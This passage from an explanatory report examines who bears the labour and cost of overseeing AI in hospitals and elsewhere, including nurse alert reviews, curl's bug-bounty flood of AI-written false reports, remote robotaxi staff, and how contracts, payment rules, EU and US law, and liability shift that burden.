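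A hospital saves labour costs when it leaves an oversight task undone, but the harm to patients can far outweigh the saving. When the performance of the model at Penn declined, patients missed conversations they might have had about their wishes.

### What nurses told AI Now

In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the AI industry, published a study of nurses, who do most of the work in the alert table. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose story combines the experiences of real nurses. In one night shift she deals with at least eight kinds of AI. She corrects AI-written summaries and orders, and leaves one patient because a remote nurse, whose name and location she never learns, sends her to check on another. She had asked not to work that night, but could not find anyone able to override the scheduling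 software.

The evidence behind Susan comes from eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, according to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news summary. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United. Tech Policy Press's *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes the union as one of the earliest and most forceful labour opponents of AI in its members' workplaces, though the union does not reject the technology outright. The AI Now Institute also takes a position, calling its health research "action-oriented" and listing worker dignity and democratic accountability among its concerns in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*.

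Wells and Park acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how common these experiences are or to compare types of hospital. The study is useful for finding tasks that a manager might overlook, but not for estimating an average number of hours.

The AI Now study examines three tools in depth, including Timpani, scheduling software that HCA Healthcare uses in more than 130 hospitals. Nurses said Timpani had given them six shifts in a row (El Financiero, *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos*, 2026), ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. A month earlier, Twenter's *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (2026) had reported similar complaints from several HCA locations. HCA replied to the study that the views of 16 union members cannot measure how well the software works, and that the software has saved nurse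 managers a great deal of time.

Rostering software could save managers time while adding work for nurses. Suppose, as an invented example, that it saves a manager five hours a week on the roster for 40 nurses. If each nurse then spends more than seven and a half extra minutes a week arranging swaps and chasing corrections, the unit loses time overall. A hospital that timed only its managers would record a five-hour saving whether or not the unit lost time.

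Concern about extra work extends beyond union members. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, a national nursing organisation, said in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) that tools developed without nurses' input could make their work more burdensome. He also said nurses would have to learn to describe their care aloud for scribes to record it. But he was enthusiastic about sepsis models, which can combine small changes in a patient's condition that a person might not connect.

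Other staff have gained time, including the clinicians at UW Health and the nurses in Taiwan. Scientific American reports that studies of AI scribes have found time savings ranging from negligible to 22 minutes a day. These gains come from tools that take over part of an existing task, whereas many of the complaints to AI Now concern tools that give nurses instructions or produce work that nurses have to correct.

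The time a nurse saves with one tool can be taken up by another. On the more generous estimate, the Taiwanese system saves each nurse about an hour a month, which twelve alerts would use up if each took five minutes to handle.

### Maintainers who sort AI-written reports

Some of the work of overseeing AI falls on people who never chose to use it. Curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has about 30 billion installations by the project's own rough count. A small group of maintainers led by Daniel Stenberg looks after it. The project used to run a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine security flaws. AI made it easy to produce convincing reports of flaws that did not exist.

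Stenberg explained in ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* that a person has to read every security report and work out what it means, and that a false report takes longer to dismiss when it is well written. The maintainers cannot safely ignore reports, because one might describe a real flaw in software that much of the internet uses.

LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that Stenberg added a question to the submission form about whether the reporter had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned people who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026, curl ended the bounty because of too many worthless reports.

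The reward mattered because it could make reports worth sending even if they were unlikely to be valid. Suppose a report takes ten minutes to produce with AI, has a one in 100 chance of being valid and earns US$1,000 if it is. The sender can expect to earn US$10 per report, or US$60 an hour. If a maintainer needs an hour to assess each report, the project spends an average of 100 hours for every valid flaw. The sender does none of this work, so it doesn't discourage them from sending more reports. Ending the bounty removes the sender's expected income, but careful researchers also lose the reward because of other people's reports.

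Since about March 2026, reports to curl have been much better, though Stenberg still describes the situation as chaotic. A valid report can take more labour than a false one because someone has to fix the flaw. That work makes the software safer, so an estimator should not count it as waste, but it still takes up maintainers' time.

### Remote staff

A service that looks automatic to its customers may rely on remote workers. Robotaxi companies, for example, employ staff who help when a car's software cannot determine how to proceed, such as at a blocked road. The cost per car depends mainly on how many cars each person can support. At an assumed labour cost of US$30 an hour, one person for every 20 cars adds US$1.50 to each hour of driving and one for every two cars adds US$15, compared with US$30 for a human driver.

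The company pays these workers, so its accounts include the cost of this oversight even if its passengers never see the work. A company could halve that cost by moving the job to a place where wages are half as high, but the same number of people would still do the work. The accounts would not include the time other drivers or an ambulance crew spend waiting behind a stalled car.

Hospitals that review alerts remotely can still leave much of the work to bedside staff. Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto pays for both remote and bedside review, because bedside staff must check every alert from the central monitoring team. At UCHealth, remote nurses screen the alerts first, which should save bedside staff some interruptions. A hospital can compare the two arrangements by adding up the minutes that remote and bedside staff spend on each alert.

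### Patients who have follow-up tests

Patients also lose time when a false alarm leads to another test. In Aberdeen's GEMINI study, the extra AI check led specialists to recall 44 women who did not have cancer. Assuming each woman spent four hours travelling, waiting and having tests, they lost 176 hours in total. The specialists spent at most about 110 hours on all the extra reviews and recalls.

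No hospital budget includes those hours. The recalls also uncovered 11 cancers that routine reading had missed, so many women might accept the risk of an unnecessary appointment. But a net benefit for the group does not compensate the women who have unnecessary tests, because the AI finds cancers in other women.

Patients can also lose a nurse's time without having a test or setting off an alert, as when a nurse in Modesto leaves a high-risk patient to check a false alarm. The high-risk patient is unlikely to learn the reason for the delay.

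### Who finally pays

The person who does oversight work may not be the one who ultimately pays for it. Economists make the same distinction with taxes. A shop sends sales tax to the government, but its customers pay part of it if the shop raises its prices. Economists call this final distribution the incidence of the tax. The incidence of oversight costs depends on how wages, prices, staffing and service quality change in response.

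In the alert table, nurses spend about 1,720 hours a year on reviews and calls, nearly one full-time post. At US$60 an hour, that time is worth about US$103,000. The table below shows who bears this cost under several possible responses, which can happen together.

| Response | Who finally pays | What a hospital could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses fit the work in by working harder | Nurses | Missed breaks, unpaid hours, resignations |
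| Nurses spend less time with other patients | Patients | Delayed checks and treatment |
| The hospital hires another nurse and absorbs the cost | The hospital's owners, or the services it cuts | Posts, profits and other spending |
| The hospital hires another nurse and raises its prices | Insurers, employers and patients | Negotiated prices, premiums and bills |
| Nurses win higher pay for the extra work | The hospital, and then whoever pays its higher costs | Pay agreements |
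| The vendor improves the product at its own expense | The vendor, unless it raises the licence fee | Alert numbers and fees |

A hospital's ability to raise prices depends on how it is paid. Before 1983, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, tied its payments to hospitals' costs, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The Hospital as a Site of Struggle*. Medicare then moved to prospective payment, which sets the amount in advance, so extra nursing hours do not automatically bring in more money.

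Staffing decisions also affect who pays. Wells and Park argue that the United States does not have a shortage of nurses and that hospitals employ too few in order to cut costs. If they are right, a hospital that leaves existing staff to review the alerts is choosing to do so, because it could hire someone for the work. Where nurses are scarce, the hospital may have to reduce other care even if it can afford another post.

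Wages may adjust slowly, if at all. In January 2026, 15,000 nurses in New York City went on strike for safer staffing and workplace protections, and AI was one of their complaints. Nurses can try to push some of the cost back to their employers by striking, but the strike alone doesn't reveal how much of any later settlement was due to AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on pay, though they did not study oversight work separately.

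There is also little evidence on staffing. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports a union's statement that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses as a direct result of AI. If so, the hospital turned a time saving into a cash saving. The laid-off nurses would lose their wages, and any colleagues who had to check the software's work would have more to do. Whether the hospital gained overall would depend on how the 12 salaries compare with the software's cost, the remaining nurses' hours and what happened to patients.

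For most systems, nobody has traced the cost to the people and budgets that bear it. Wang and Wang describe who does the work, but state that their review does not formally analyse who ultimately bears the cost. Wells and Park note that little is known about how AI will produce savings or revenue for health care providers. Owens and colleagues call for studies that follow systems after deployment.

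A hospital group could provide some of the missing evidence by introducing an AI system in randomly chosen hospitals first. It would need to record overtime, unpaid hours, resignations and nursing time per patient for a year or more, both in those hospitals and in the ones still waiting for the system. The comparison would show how staff and patients absorb the cost. The effect on prices would be harder to detect, because a hospital usually negotiates prices for all its services together, and one nursing post is a tiny part of the total.

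## How contracts, payment rules and law move the cost

Contracts, payment rules and the law influence a hospital's decision to hire someone to review alerts or leave the work to its existing nurses. The contract with the seller affects who tests an update. Payment rules determine which services bring in money, and the law determines who must monitor a system and who is liable when it fails. Changing any of these can move the cost of oversight to someone else, and a few changes also reduce the total amount of work.

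### Contracts

In September 2026 a UK commission that advises the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) recommended that contracts for medical AI set out the risk controls and regulatory commitments of both sides. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission hoped this would keep frontline staff from "carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". In MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), the government accepted all 44 recommendations.

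Writing responsibilities down does not settle who should take them on, and standard contracts offer limited help. The EU's AI Act provides for free, voluntary model terms, which EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, but they cover contracts between an AI company and its suppliers. Model clauses for public buyers in the EU, published in March 2025, leave the two sides to negotiate payment and liability.

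The table lists terms that a hospital could negotiate.

| Term | Who is likely to bear the cost if the contract is silent | What the hospital could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring data | Hospital analysts, who have to extract it | Automatic export of scores, inputs and software versions |
| Testing after an update | The hospital | Tests by the seller, or payment for the hospital's hours |
| Users' error reports | Clinicians, often in unpaid time | A discount or paid hours |
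| Suspension after a fault | The hospital, which pays the licence fee while staff take back the task | No fee during the suspension |
| Exit | The hospital | Copies of the logs and help with withdrawal |

Having the seller do some of the testing can reduce the total work. Suppose a seller releases four updates a year and each takes a hospital 20 hours to test. A hundred hospitals would spend 8,000 hours a year. If half the testing is the same everywhere and the seller does that half once per update, the total falls to 4,040 hours. Who pays for testing also affects how often the seller releases updates. A seller has little reason to combine small updates if it pays nothing for testing, but it might delay an update that would help patients if it has to pay for all of it.

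A contract could also make the seller pay for excess false alarms. At Michigan's rates, Epic's sepsis model would produce about 800 true alerts and 5,320 false ones in four months. If the contract required a PPV of 20 percent, it would allow 3,200 false alarms for the same 800 true alerts. At five minutes each and US$60 an hour, the 2,120 excess alarms would cost the seller US$10,600, or about US$32,000 a year. But the seller could avoid the charge by raising the alert threshold and missing more cases, so the contract would have to set a minimum sensitivity too. Checking sensitivity with the 500-hour chart review described earlier would cost US$30,000, nearly all of a year's compensation. An automatic count from health records would be much cheaper, though less complete.

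Two of the 16 radiologists in Chow and colleagues' study thought sellers should compensate hospitals for performance feedback, for example with a discount or paid research time. Either is probably safer than paying per report, which could encourage worthless reports like those sent to curl.

Small buyers have little power to win such terms. NHS Midlands and Lancashire's *AI in UK Healthcare* points out that hospital trusts have procurement specialists and safety officers, whereas a single general practice cannot realistically negotiate liability with a seller. Government rules can help these buyers. HTN reports that the UK government, in an earlier policy response, accepted that manufacturers should work with health institutions before deployment to provide evidence that a product is likely to perform safely in the local setting. This would move part of the cost of local testing to the seller.

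### Payment rules

*Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between paying for AI as technology and paying for it as medical care. A licence for an AI scribe counts as technology. A US hospital pays for it from its IT budget, and it brings in no new revenue directly. Software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease counts as medical care and has its own billing code, 92229, so a clinic can charge for each use. Private insurers pay about 2.8 times as much for it as Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public programmes.

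Few tools earn much this way. Of more than 500 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared, only two had over 10,000 paid claims in four years. Medicare also makes temporary extra payments for some new technologies, but Jain and colleagues doubt that these can keep up with the growth of AI.

None of these payments covers the hours staff spend monitoring a tool. Suppose a clinic carries out 1,000 retinal checks a year at an invented fee of US$45 each. A 75-hour audit at US$60 an hour would cost US$4,500, a tenth of the income from the checks, and the clinic would earn the same fees without it. If the insurer cut the fee by more than 10 percent for clinics without an audit, the audit would pay for itself. At a clinic with only 100 checks a year, the audit would use up all the income from them, so the clinic would need to share the audit work or stop offering the checks.

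Japan's 2022 national fee schedule made the safe management of AI image-reading software a condition of the highest radiology management fee, which certain advanced hospitals can claim. A hospital that neglects this work risks losing the fee, although the fee does not pay for monitoring by the hour.

How a seller charges also affects the amount of oversight. A seller paid per use earns more when clinicians use the tool more, even for unnecessary screening, and each extra result may need a review. If the price instead depends on outcomes, the seller might receive a share of the savings when fewer heart-failure patients return to hospital. This gives the seller a reason to make the tool work well, but it can backfire if the measure is easy to manipulate. For example, software that suggests billing codes can earn its seller more by making patients look sicker than they are, and someone then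 has to audit the codes.

Patients can end up paying too. Jain and colleagues note that some pay out of pocket to have AI help interpret their mammograms.

### Duties of sellers and hospitals

The EU AI Act divides oversight of high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, including data from deployers.

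The Act does not specify how many hours or people oversight needs, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital could assign the job to a nurse who already has a full load of patients, although the word "support" gives the nurse grounds to ask for more time. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, which gives a union a chance to raise the issue of staffing. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams often offer an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight and assume that is enough.

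Deployers have to follow the provider's instructions for use, so a provider can create work for a hospital that deploys its system. For example, requiring a second nurse to confirm every alert would cost the provider almost nothing, but it could double the time the hospital's nurses spend on reviews.

If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep any system logs under its control for at least six months. A hospital whose seller holds the logs therefore needs a contractual right to see them, or it may be unable to investigate a miss.

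These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated to October 2026), gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. EU lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a reform of the device rules could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members sell testing and certification, so they have a financial interest in strict rules.

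In the United States, the FDA requires manufacturers to track and report problems with their devices after sale. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused. They must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules cover known harm, so they do little to make hospitals look for cases the AI missed. The FDA also lets a manufacturer agree a plan for future changes and then update its AI without a new application, as Chow and colleagues explain. This saves the manufacturer work, but hospitals may have to retest the software more often.

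In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. It recommends clear governance, regular monitoring, staff training and confidential reporting of AI safety incidents. The guidance is voluntary, but hospitals that follow it would have to provide the staff for most of this work.

| Rule | Who must supply the staff | Position in December 2026 |
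|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14: design for oversight | Provider | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26: oversee, monitor, suspend and report | Deployer | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 72: analyse performance after sale | Provider, with data from deployers | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA reporting of device problems | Manufacturer and hospital | In force |
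| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Hospital | Voluntary |

Much of the AI that hospitals use falls outside device law. HTN reports that, under MHRA guidance, AI scribes are not medical devices if they are intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The MHRA advises users to consider what they need to do to deploy these products safely, which leaves that work with the buyer.

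A hospital that builds its own model has no seller to share the work of overseeing it. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that the law should not treat these models as commercial devices or leave them unregulated.

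### Who answers for an error

After an accident, blame often falls on the last person who could have prevented it. Elish, the anthropologist who studied Sepsis Watch, calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator can absorb the blame, even for events they had little control over, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

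*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the usual way of using medical AI can reduce a clinician's role to a "sense check" on the system's advice, yet leave the clinician legally accountable for the decision. Under negligence law in England and Wales, a clinician could well be solely liable for harm that began with a software defect. In an NHS hospital, the public indemnity scheme would normally pay the compensation, but the clinician could still face an investigation and professional discipline.

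The main reply is that the professional is best placed to catch the error. A doctor who was in the room can see that a draft note has attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. At St. Rose, Hart found the dialysis catheter because he examined the woman himself. If nobody at the bedside were responsible, people might approve whatever the software produced. A radiologist in Chow and colleagues' study said that a doctor who lets a poorly performing model continue neglects a basic duty to patients.

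This argument is strong for errors that the professional can see and has time to check. It fails for patients the system never flagged and for a gradual decline that shows up only across thousands of cases. It is also weak when a clinic allows 90 seconds for a check that takes more than four minutes. In those cases the hospital or the seller has more control over the risk than the professional does.

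Putting liability on the reviewer can also waste time. In Lijo's model of checking, an error rate of 1 percent justifies 0.8 minutes of checking per draft if an undetected error loses ten hours, and 23.9 minutes if it loses 1,000 hours. A doctor who fears a lawsuit might treat a ten-hour error like a 1,000-hour one and spend 23 extra minutes on every draft. The hospital would pay for that time, or the doctor would work it unpaid. If the hospital faced no liability, it would have less reason to provide the time or to look for a better product.

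The UK commission received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and respondents disagreed about who should be liable. According to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), some chose the professional who uses the system, some the organisation that deploys it and some the manufacturer. Many wanted liability divided according to each party's role. Medical Protection, which defends and indemnifies doctors, welcomed the commission's warning about liability sinks but was disappointed that the commission made no specific proposals to change product liability law.

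The EU is making that change through a 2024 directive that extends product liability to software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A missing safety update can count as a defect if the manufacturer was able to supply it. This gives sellers a financial reason to maintain their products, though patients may find it hard to prove that a missed alert caused the harm. Comité de Bioética de España's *Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (2026), a joint opinion from Portugal, Spain and Italy, warns that overlapping EU rules can also leave gaps in liability.

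### Proposals to share the cost

Three proposals would move oversight work away from staff who now fit it around their other duties.

| Proposal | Who pays at first | What it encourages | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring funded by the seller | Seller, which may raise its fees | Products that are cheap to monitor | The seller reports favourable results |
| A shared regional service | Member hospitals or a public funder | Common tests and fewer repeated tasks | The service overlooks local problems |
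| Protected staff time | The hospital | Fewer needless alerts | Managers take the time back when the ward is busy |

Fang and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring sellers to enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment. A seller could meet that requirement by providing a data feed and leaving the hospital to analyse it, so the rule would also need to specify who does the analysis. A seller that did the analysis would be judging its own product. Fang and colleagues propose independent oversight, which in radiology could come from the American College of Radiology's accreditation programme. The seller could pay for the monitoring while the independent body chose the tests and published the results. Fang's team has an interest in wider monitoring because it developed a monitoring tool. That tool needs labelled cases for each new use, and someone would have to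 pay for the labelling.

Regional services would help small hospitals most. Suppose ten hospitals each spend 1,440 hours a year on fixed oversight of the same ten models, and a shared team could do 400 hours of that work once for all ten. The total would fall by a quarter, from 14,400 hours to 10,800. Most of the remaining work would still need local patients and staff. One of Chow and colleagues' interviewees wanted regional imaging networks to take over AI governance so that individual trusts were not overstretched, while another warned that regional directives may not match what a trust needs. The American College of Radiology has launched a national registry that tracks how imaging AI performs, which could help a hospital tell whether a problem is local or comes from the product.

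When staff get protected time for oversight, their employer has to pay for work that was previously hidden. In the earlier sepsis example, a hospital that freed nurses for all their reviews and calls would have to pay about US$103,000 a year for extra staff, which would give managers a reason to reduce false alarms. A model with twice the PPV at the same sensitivity could save the hospital about half of that money. If nurses absorbed the work instead, the hospital's accounts would show no saving from the same improvement.

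For an alert system like this one, protected time would also cover far more of the work than the other proposals would, because nurses do most of the work. If a contract moved all the monitoring to the seller, nurses would still get as many alerts as before, unless the monitoring led the seller to improve the model.
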